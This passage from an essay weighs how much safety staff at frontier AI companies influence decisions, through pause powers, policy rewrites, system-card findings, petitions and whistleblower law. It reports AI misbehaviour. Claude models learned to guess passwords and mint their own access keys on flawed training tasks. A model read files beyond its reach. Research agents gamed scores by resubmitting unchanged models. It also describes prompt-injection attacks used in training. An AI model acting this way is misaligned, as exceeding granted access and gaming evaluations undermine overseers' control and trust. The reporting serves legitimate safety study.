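OpenAI has since given some staff limited power to pause training and testing runs. Its monitoring system now sends the most serious alerts to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This power does not cover releases, but staff can use it without first persuading the chief executive. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored activity uses, which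 leaders could have put to other work.

OpenAI has argued for a further change that could matter more. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI makes this a firm rule, a run would need a written safety case to continue, and staff would no longer have to find a reason to stop it. OpenAI was still working on the framework when it published the post.

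No binding rule seems to have required Anthropic's August pause. The company's policy commits it to delay in certain competitive situations, and otherwise only to "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic has not said publicly who proposed the pause or whether anyone argued against it. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, considered OpenAI's pause a positive sign, but also noted that nothing guaranteed either company would give itself enough time before moving on.

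### How Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause

Anthropic's earlier, stricter policy set levels of capability and the protections each level would require, and it committed the company to pausing development if it could not provide them (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The original 2023 text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, described this as a temporary pause in training more powerful models whenever scaling outpaced the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic removed the commitment when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026.

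Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
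- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if a less careful competitor is close behind. Safety staff could once have told leaders that the policy required a pause in that situation, but they would now have to persuade leaders that pausing was worthwhile.

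Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company paused, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace, and the careful company could lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that competition had increased and effective regulation was lacking. In return, the company now publishes Risk Reports and safety goals that outsiders can judge it by. Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

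The main advocate of the change worked on safety policy. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the author, apparently Holden Karnofsky, takes "significant responsibility" for the change and reports pushing for it for about a year and leading the drafting. This is among the best-documented claims of influence from inside a frontier AI company. The post identifies the decision and how the author influenced it, and the outcome matches what the author wanted. Anthropic might have dropped the commitment anyway, because its leaders had strong commercial reasons to do so.

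This case also suggests that worried people won't always press for stricter rules once they join a company. The author believed that the new policy was better for safety, and may be right. Still, a candidate who hopes to make a company's commitments firmer can expect some colleagues with the same fears to argue for more flexibility.

Critics objected partly because of how Anthropic had presented the earlier policy. According to the Forum post, Anthropic had always been able to revise that policy, and its text had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. The author accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the commitment was binding. One critic, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had never described the policy in conversation as conditional on what other companies did.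 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises worthless. Someone who takes a job because of a company's safety framework may see the company change it after they join. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

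### Shorter tests and narrower rules

A company can also weaken a safety check by allowing less time for it. The best-known report of this concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to The Verge, a spokesperson told the Washington Post that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety, but an unnamed representative acknowledged that the company had squeezed the safety review into a single week. That representative called this "just not the best way to do it" and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach. The case is more than two years old and is weak evidence about OpenAI's practice today, but it shows that the people doing the tests may not control the timetable, even when the framework requires the tests.

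Anthropic's changelog records some less visible changes. In October 2024 the company lengthened the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. That reason is plausible, and safety staff may well have asked for the change. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The changelog does not record who proposed either change or whether any staff objected.

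### Whether Anthropic's policy led competitors to adopt their own

Safety frameworks are the usual example of one company's safety practices spreading to others, and their publication dates are consistent with this. Anthropic published its framework on September 19, 2023. OpenAI's first framework followed on December 18, 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, and Google DeepMind's followed on May 17, 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a framework.

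But METR had introduced the idea earlier in 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have taken it from METR. Governments were also asking for similar policies. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, days after Google DeepMind published its framework, 16 companies promised to produce one. Anthropic's example may have made the idea look practical and refusal look worse, and could have brought the other frameworks forward by some months. Showing that it did more would take evidence from inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind, such as a dated memo proposing a framework because Anthropic had one.

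The frameworks also differed in the powers they created. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's first version, praised it for letting the board overrule the company's leaders and described this as rare among frontier companies, so OpenAI had not simply copied Anthropic. If a company's example does spread, its retreats may spread too. Mowshowitz raised this worry about the 2026 rewrite, arguing that other companies would have little reason to commit to a pause if Anthropic could not keep its own commitment.

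## Checking whether the company uses what its safety staff produce

Most safety staff cannot block a release, but they can still influence the company by producing useful work, such as a test, a training method or a warning about a flaw in a model. This works best when the work takes few resources to adopt or also improves the product, because few people then have a reason to object. A company is also most likely to adopt such work whoever proposes it, so its adoption is weaker evidence that a particular employee made a difference.

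### Ten people at a careless company

In January 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued for this channel in *Ten people on the inside*. He imagined a company rushing to build powerful AI, whose leaders sometimes talk about the risks but don't take seriously the danger that their own models will act against human wishes. Ten employees do take it seriously, but they have so little political capital that the most they can do is make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. Their safety measures have to require few resources and must not make anyone else's job harder, or colleagues will undo them.

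Shlegeris believed that ten thoughtful people in this position could still substantially reduce the risk from their company. They could do alignment research, put in place measures that need few resources, and collect evidence of danger that might persuade leaders to do more. He expected many more worried people outside such a company than inside it, so he wanted outsiders to prepare research that ten busy insiders could use.

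His argument applies mostly to the first few safety staff at a company. By Olson's headcounts, one more person would have enlarged xAI's safety staff by a third or a half, and OpenAI's by 0.5%. Shlegeris exempted Anthropic, explaining in the discussion below *Ten people on the inside* that many people there would already try to put reasonable safety measures in place, so one more would add much less. He thought a job there might still make sense, especially for someone whose research other companies could use.

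### How much computing power they would have

Shlegeris sometimes imagined the team of ten having 3% of the company's computing power. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, an equal share for ten of them would be only 1%. The commenter who had persuaded him to go higher expected some of the team's requests, such as adapting a model to make forecasts and give advice, to be obviously reasonable and useful for other purposes too.

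Another commenter, whom others call Rohin (apparently Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind), started at 1% and lowered his estimate to about 0.3%. He reasoned that safety teams usually need less computing power than the teams building more capable models, and that the company would presumably value the ten's work less than other research, or its other researchers would already be doing it. He thought a well-chosen ten might still get 1%.

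At 3%, each of the ten would have three times the average researcher's share, and at 0.3%, each would have a little under a third of the average. Shah did not think the argument depended on this difference, because a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

Another comment compared the 3% with a promise OpenAI made in 2023 to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Spread evenly, that is 5% of the 2023 total each year, or less than 3% of the company's current total if it has grown more than 1.7 times since. The commenter said OpenAI broke the promise. A company that cares less about safety would be unlikely to give more.

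### Whether useful measures can avoid obstructing anyone

Shah's main objection was that almost every useful safety measure affects someone else's work. Even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. Someone replied that he was relying too much on his experience of Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. Shah accepted that some measures would cause only minor trouble, particularly if the company also got something it wanted from them.

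Commenters also described ways a company could shut the ten out. It could keep teams from sharing information, stop hiring worried people because they cause problems, or move its most important project to a small trusted group. Teams can also fail to share information without anyone intending it. Shah considered poor communication normal in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people, and OpenAI's unheard warning before the Hugging Face break-in fits that description.

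A commenter, Zac, thought Shlegeris "far overestimates the influence and resources" of such staff. Shah agreed that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would probably not achieve much. The reply conceded that at least some of the ten would need more drive and political skill than most safety researchers have. This makes the claim about their influence narrower but more believable. A candidate who lacks these qualities should find out whether someone on the team has them.

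Often that person is a manager, who is paid to convince decision-makers that the team's work matters. In the earlier formula, this advocacy raises H, the chance that decision-makers hear the employee in time. A candidate cannot always rely on it, because managers compete with other teams for resources and leaders may prefer research that supports the company's public image. An outside researcher has to hope that someone at the company reads the work, thinks it good enough to change plans for, and uses it. Outside work can still have a large effect, and some of the research that companies now do began elsewhere.

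### What companies changed after testing their models

The best public evidence that a company uses its safety staff's work is in system cards, the reports on testing that companies publish with new models. Three cases from the summer of 2026 show safety work being used at different points: in training the model about to be released, in the product built around it, and in training the next model.

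The first case is Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that hides malicious instructions in material an AI agent will read while working for a user. In OpenAI's tests of these attacks, the model's resistance rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means failures fell by a factor of about 18. OpenAI also tested whether people could trick Astra into giving dangerous help. Half the prompts in those tests came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data, to check that the model had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

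In this case, a tool for finding weaknesses became part of the training that fixed them. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to adopt it, since few customers would let an agent read their email if one malicious message could hijack the agent. A competent replacement team would probably have got the same kind of training approved.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post opposing jobs at these companies, argues that the companies strongly select against research that does not help them build superintelligence, and that they can use even tests of dangerous abilities to improve their products. If so, a company's adoption of safety work mostly shows that the work was useful to the company.

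Other changes around Astra are harder to explain that way. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began requiring models of Astra's class to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them, and then to go through a period of restricted use before wider access inside the company. OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour to customers' use of Astra whenever the model used tools, which it said took significant computing power. When it had to move paused work to more secure systems, OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. These measures slowed people down and cost money, so they went well beyond what Shlegeris's ten could have obtained. The break-in had also made OpenAI's leaders unusually willing to accept the delay and expense.

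The second case is from June. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it found that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and that they could do better in some areas of child safety. Anthropic dealt with most of this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. It put off changes to training until later models.

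This is close to the kind of measure Shlegeris had in mind, because it was quick and required no retraining. But it protects fewer people than retraining would, because businesses that build their own products on the model write their own instructions, so their users do not automatically benefit. Three months later, the system prompt was still making up for some weaknesses in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that the instructions on claude.ai improved its responses.

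The third case is in the same system card. Fairly early in training, staff reading the model's work noticed that some tasks rewarded destructive shortcuts. A few tasks presented a login screen without supplying a password, and the model learned to guess common ones such as "admin123". In more extreme cases it created new access keys for itself. Staff then built a test from tasks that had not had this flaw in training. Every production Claude model they tested looked for a way to log in on every trial. Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious in about 20% of trials.

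Anthropic then checked all its training tasks in which a model operates a computer through its screen. About half either rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. Staff had missed this because they had tested the tasks on older models that were too weak to find the tricks, and had not rechecked old tasks after improving their methods. Anthropic removed the affected tasks from future training runs until it could fix them.

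The finding changed how Anthropic would train its next models, but Anthropic still released Mythos 5.1 with the habit. In February, by contrast, it had fixed the faulty tasks and redone part of the training. Doing the same here could have meant losing half the tasks of this type in the middle of a run. A candidate for an evaluation job should therefore ask both whether and when the company acts on findings.

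### What the companies' accounts leave out

Companies choose which findings to publish, and they rarely list the ones that changed nothing. Three successes would be impressive if staff had raised four serious problems, but much less so if they had raised forty. The accounts of these cases also leave out who argued for each change, who opposed it, and what leaders would have done without the advice. They are evidence that the companies used safety work, but not of how much difference any employee made.

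Companies can also change numbers after publishing them. Fortune (2026) compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra. The reported hallucination rate (how often a model makes things up) was 4.2% in the copies saved up to 3:11 p.m. on launch day. By 5:20 p.m., OpenAI had changed that figure and four others. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs, and that it had made fixes so the numbers were its best estimates.

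Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the list of limitations in Astra's system card. It added that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. OpenAI recorded the change in a public log, which is better than editing silently, but people who read the card at launch saw a less cautious version.

In an unusual check, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked whether a near-final draft of the alignment section was fair. The model's review called the draft accurate and "unusually candid", but listed some omissions. The draft mentioned only in aggregate two worrying observations that staff had grouped with a published incident, and it left out some weaknesses that staff knew of in their tests. Anthropic replied that it needed outside partners' approval to describe the two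 observations. Publishing the criticism counts in Anthropic's favour, although the reviewer was its own product and worked under instructions about what to keep confidential.

Safety staff can't report problems they have missed. An outside partner testing Fable 5.1 found that in one of thousands of trials the model had read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught both this and the more serious cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in the summer. Someone who mainly wants to find such problems may do as well working for an outside evaluator, if the evaluator has enough access.

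### How much one more researcher adds

AI can now do some of the work safety researchers are hired to do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that make models behave better. It studied ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, flattery and revealing private information.

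For each failure, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a method, wrote it up, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. The agents could see each other's results and build on them. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions.

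The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each test:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model's score went from 60% to 80%, the method had closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any test fails to improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

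The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had not been told about, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

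Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, not counting the chips used for training. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for eight hours' work on an idea.

However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, against about four human ideas per failure, so luck helped the agents more. Researchers at frontier companies might have done better than the 28 participants, given more time and resources. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Anthropic sells the model that ran the agents.

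A smaller experiment came closer to real company work. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It could create training data but not invent new training methods. Its best attempt, which used about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit covered only those ten failures, so the result does not mean that Sonnet 5 reproduced most of that training. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

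Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

Much alignment research can't be scored reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that if such research is automated, it could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. This could happen even if no AI was trying to sabotage the work, and it could make a company confident that a dangerous model was safe. Results on ten well-measured failures do little to address this risk.

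Hiring another person to propose fixes for problems that already have good tests therefore probably adds less than it did a few years ago. People who notice new problems, build tests for them and judge whether a result is real are harder to replace. For example, Anthropic staff found the password-guessing problem by reading the model's work, and only then built a test for it.

Cheap automated research could also give the ten employees Shlegeris describes hundreds of promising methods within days. Their share of computing power would then limit them more than their small number would. They would still have to persuade other teams to use the methods, and a company that can make only a few safety changes at a time would leave most of the methods unused.

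## Checking whether staff objections change decisions

Employees who cannot block a decision can still object to it, alone or together. Since 2018, thousands of staff at AI companies have signed petitions, several of which won at least part of what the signers wanted. These successes mostly concerned a military contract, a political donation or the choice of chief executive. The evidence that staff objections have slowed work on a model is much weaker.

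### Why companies listen to some objections and not others

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of how people respond when their organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. He argued that voice works better when backed by the threat of exit, even an unspoken one. An employee's objection therefore has the most influence when the employee could really leave and losing them would hurt the company. For example, a researcher with rare skills and an offer from a competitor has more influence than one whose visa depends on the job and whose work any of five colleagues could take over.

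Exit can also weaken voice because, as Hirschman pointed out, the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and fewer of those who remain are willing to complain. Leaving also doesn't protect anyone from a harm that affects the public. Parents who move their children from a bad public school to a private one still live in a town where other children are poorly educated. Similarly, someone who quits a frontier AI company faces the same risk from its models as before, so they may have good reason to stay and argue for longer than they would at an ordinary company.

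People can also stay quiet for too long to protect their influence. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia policy in the State Department and the White House until 1966, called this the "effectiveness trap" in a 1968 article for The Atlantic, *How Could Vietnam Happen?* Officials who doubted the war said little because they wanted to keep their influence for later decisions. Each silence could seem reasonable, but there was always another decision to save influence for.

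Thomson also described how the White House made dissent harmless. George Ball, a senior official who opposed escalating the war, became the accepted devil's advocate. This let Ball feel that he had spoken up and his colleagues feel that they had listened, while the war continued. Hirschman, who discussed Thomson's article in his book, added that a dissenter in this role loses power by becoming predictable and in practice gives up the threat to resign in protest.

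A safety team can end up in Ball's position. If leaders expect it to object to every release, they learn little from another objection. It is still sensible to choose which objections to raise, as the trusted adviser Nanda described does. One way to tell patience from the trap is to ask the employee which decision they are saving their influence for, and whether they have ever used it.

### Five cases since 2018

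| Case | Demand | Signers | What the company did | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel a Pentagon contract and never build warfare technology | About 4,000 | Let the contract expire and pledged not to build AI weapons | The pledge lasted until February 2025 |
| OpenAI's chief executive, November 2023 | Bring back Sam Altman and replace the board | More than 700 of about 770 staff | Altman returned and most directors left | Yes |
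| Military use of AI, 2026 | Refuse to loosen limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Nearly 1,000 at Google and OpenAI | OpenAI made a Pentagon deal, then added limits on surveillance | Unclear |
| OpenAI's political activities, 2026 | Concerns about political activities, including money for a group that opposes strict AI rules | No public count | OpenAI published its position, and its president dropped plans for a second $25 million gift | Uncertain |
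| July 2026 letter | US support for tools to slow automated AI development | 1,324 | Company leaders endorsed a slower pace and signed a nonbinding accord | Too early to tell |

Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage. Fewer than 5% of employees at Google's parent company, Alphabet, signed a petition against it, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018, Google said it would not renew its Project Maven contract when it ran out the next year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for some kinds of surveillance, but it continued some work with the military.

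Google would probably have renewed the contract without the protest, but the contract was small for a company of its size, and other contractors carried on the work. When Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, it argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. By then it had also become less tolerant of protest, having fired dozens of employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with Israel.

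The OpenAI staff who wanted Altman reinstated in November 2023 met both of Hirschman's conditions unusually well. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they could leave at once, and OpenAI could hardly have survived losing over 90% of its staff. Within five days of the board removing him, Altman had agreed to return, and he is still chief executive three years later.

Many signers also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Investors wanted Altman back too. The case shows how much power a nearly united staff can have, but the staff used it to restore a leader who wanted to grow the company, against directors who had a duty to its public mission. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and had voted as a director to remove Altman, also signed the staff letter.

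### Military contracts and political money

Later petitions have drawn signers from more than one company. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies had asked their leaders to join their competitor Anthropic in resisting military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. The Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

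A joint petition addresses a weakness of the Maven protest, that another company could take the work. If staff at every likely supplier object, the customer has fewer alternatives. This petition didn't prevent a deal. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon in late February 2026. A few days later, after criticism from staff and the public, it added limits on domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted to having rushed the announcement. Google does not appear to have publicly adopted the limits the signers wanted. OpenAI's revision was a partial success, though it is hard to say how much staff contributed to it, because customers were also complaining loudly.

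Staff seem to have had more effect on political spending at OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours, employees' concerns about the company's political activities led to the commitments, and the public record suggests how. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and reports that on June 1 the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave staff a preview of a blog post on AI policy and political activity.

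The dispute also involved the company's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had promised $50 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation or limits on new data centres.

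*OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that many OpenAI employees' political donations aligned with the other side, which Anthropic supported. At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

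This is one of the better-documented cases of staff influence, because we know what the decision was, who made it, and what reason Brockman gave the staff. But he also faced what Yildirim calls intense backlash outside the company. The retreat came about five weeks before the midterm elections, when the super PAC had already spent tens of millions of dollars. It also may not have lasted. After Brockman joined other technology leaders in a safety accord at the White House, *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, reported a $25 million gift from the couple to the same group, though this could be either the original gift or a new one. Even a lasting retreat would not have changed how OpenAI builds or tests its models, because the decision was about how Brockman spent his own money.

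### The July 2026 letter

Both leaders and employees signed the largest joint statement so far, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Published on July 28, it warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" that work. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures as of August 2.

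The signers did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that many of the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to check that every company was complying, rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment on the letter that no actor was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

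Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Of the 20 names at the top of the list, seven hold "chief" posts, such as chief executive or chief scientist. In Hirschman's terms, this was voice directed at a government, and many of the people whom staff would normally have to persuade approved of it, so it is weak evidence that staff can overcome opposition from their leaders. It may still have helped a leader who already wanted to slow down, by showing that people at competing companies would support a slowdown.

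Company leaders soon went further in public. On September 12, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that covers independent audits and internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). On December 3, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed to set deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

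The signers had asked for an international effort and a way to pace development across companies. The accord sets up neither, though audits might later help to verify a slowdown. It does include a promise to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems, which bears directly on safety jobs. A candidate could ask a company that signed the accord what its oversight staff can do now that they could not do in August.

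The letter's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed shortly before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, linked the summer's training pauses partly to growing concern among staff, but the companies were also investigating what their models had done. Any slowdown the letter caused at OpenAI was short, since the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28, a month after the letter came out.

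### Warnings that reached OpenAI's leaders and failed

Petitions get attention because they are public. Most objections are private, and two reports from autumn 2026 describe some that failed at OpenAI.

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried in Business Standard.

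Unlike the message-board warning in May, these emails reached the decision-makers in time. In the earlier formula, H was therefore 1, but C, the chance that hearing the employees changes the decision, turned out to be very low, so better reporting channels would not have helped.

Other employees had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle. They went to top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had since begun to change its approach. That change followed the summer's break-ins and the discovery of a recording device in an executive conference room, so the earlier warnings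 may have mattered mainly by giving the company a list of things to fix.

Neither report can show how often private objections fail, because journalists look for ignored warnings after something has gone wrong, and people are unlikely to leak objections that managers quickly resolved. But both reports concern the kind of decision that safety staff most hope to influence, and in both cases the pressure to release models or keep up with competitors seems to have outweighed the objections.

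### Which demands succeeded, and who made them

Staff did best when leaders could meet their demands without slowing the main business. Google could give up one contract, and Brockman could keep $25 million. Reinstating Altman was a much larger demand, but it served the commercial interests of the staff and investors. OpenAI's executives refused the request for better monitoring when they thought it would delay a release.

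The number of signers explains less. Signatures from about 5% of Alphabet's workforce were enough to end the Maven contract, whereas the July letter had the support of several company leaders and has so far produced only promises. Hirschman's conditions help explain the difference between Maven and the failed emails. Google was competing for engineers who could easily find other jobs, and it had to worry that thousands of them might follow the dozen who left. Two people sending an email pose no such threat unless they are very hard to replace.

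None of these cases shows safety staff having more influence than other employees. Staff of every kind joined the Maven petition and the move to restore Altman. Most signers of the July letter probably didn't work in safety, since by Olson's estimate there are too few safety staff to fill the list. Even if all the safety staff threatened to leave, the companies would risk losing only a few percent of their employees.

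Safety staff may still have influence out of proportion to their numbers, because their departure would damage a company's reputation and could alarm regulators. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a public warning, two safety leads still at the company publicly supported parts of it. But if its alignment researchers left, a company could reduce the damage by pointing to the many ordinary staff who work on making models follow instructions and calling that alignment work. Safety staff probably have most influence when they can persuade colleagues outside their team to object with them, since the company needs those colleagues to keep shipping products.

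### What interviews with ethics staff found

Researchers have interviewed people in similar jobs, mostly before 2025 and mostly about fairness, privacy and other non-catastrophic harms. The results therefore describe past conditions, but they help explain why private objections fail.

Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. They found that companies often acted on ethical problems only under outside pressure, such as bad press or new regulation. OpenAI's burst of new safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern. They also found that responsible AI work depended heavily on individuals who pushed for it without much support.

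Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. Three obstacles came up repeatedly:

- Teams organised their work around product launches, so ethical concerns looked like a cause of delay.
- Companies rewarded what they could measure, and the benefits of ethics work are hard to measure.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to get anything done.

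Staff who raise concerns could also put their careers at risk, particularly if they belong to marginalised groups. Reorganisations also remain a problem, and OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026. An employee who has spent two years earning a product leader's trust can lose most of that influence when either of them moves.

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb, 2023) studied software engineers more widely, through a survey of 115 people and interviews with 21. Even engineers in fairly strong positions often could not resolve their concerns. Some held back because they depended on their jobs for their income or their right to stay in the country. This supports Hirschman's point, since people who cannot leave have less power to object.

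People with a grievance may be more willing to give interviews, and none of these studies could check whether a company would have made the same choice without the objection. No comparable interview study of safety staff at frontier AI companies appears to have come out since. Leaders of these companies pay much more attention to catastrophic risk than they did to fairness, so safety staff may have more influence than the people in these samples. But the emails at OpenAI suggest that leaders can still put a launch date ahead of a safety objection.

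### What the law protects

Employees can object more freely if the company cannot punish them for it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted anonymous ways to report risks to boards, regulators and independent experts, and protection for people who went public after other routes had failed.

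California has since made part of this law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports either of two things, as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe it:

- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
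- The company has broken the act, for example by making a false statement about such a risk.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

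Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them even without the report.

The act favours safety staff, because it covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That leaves several gaps:

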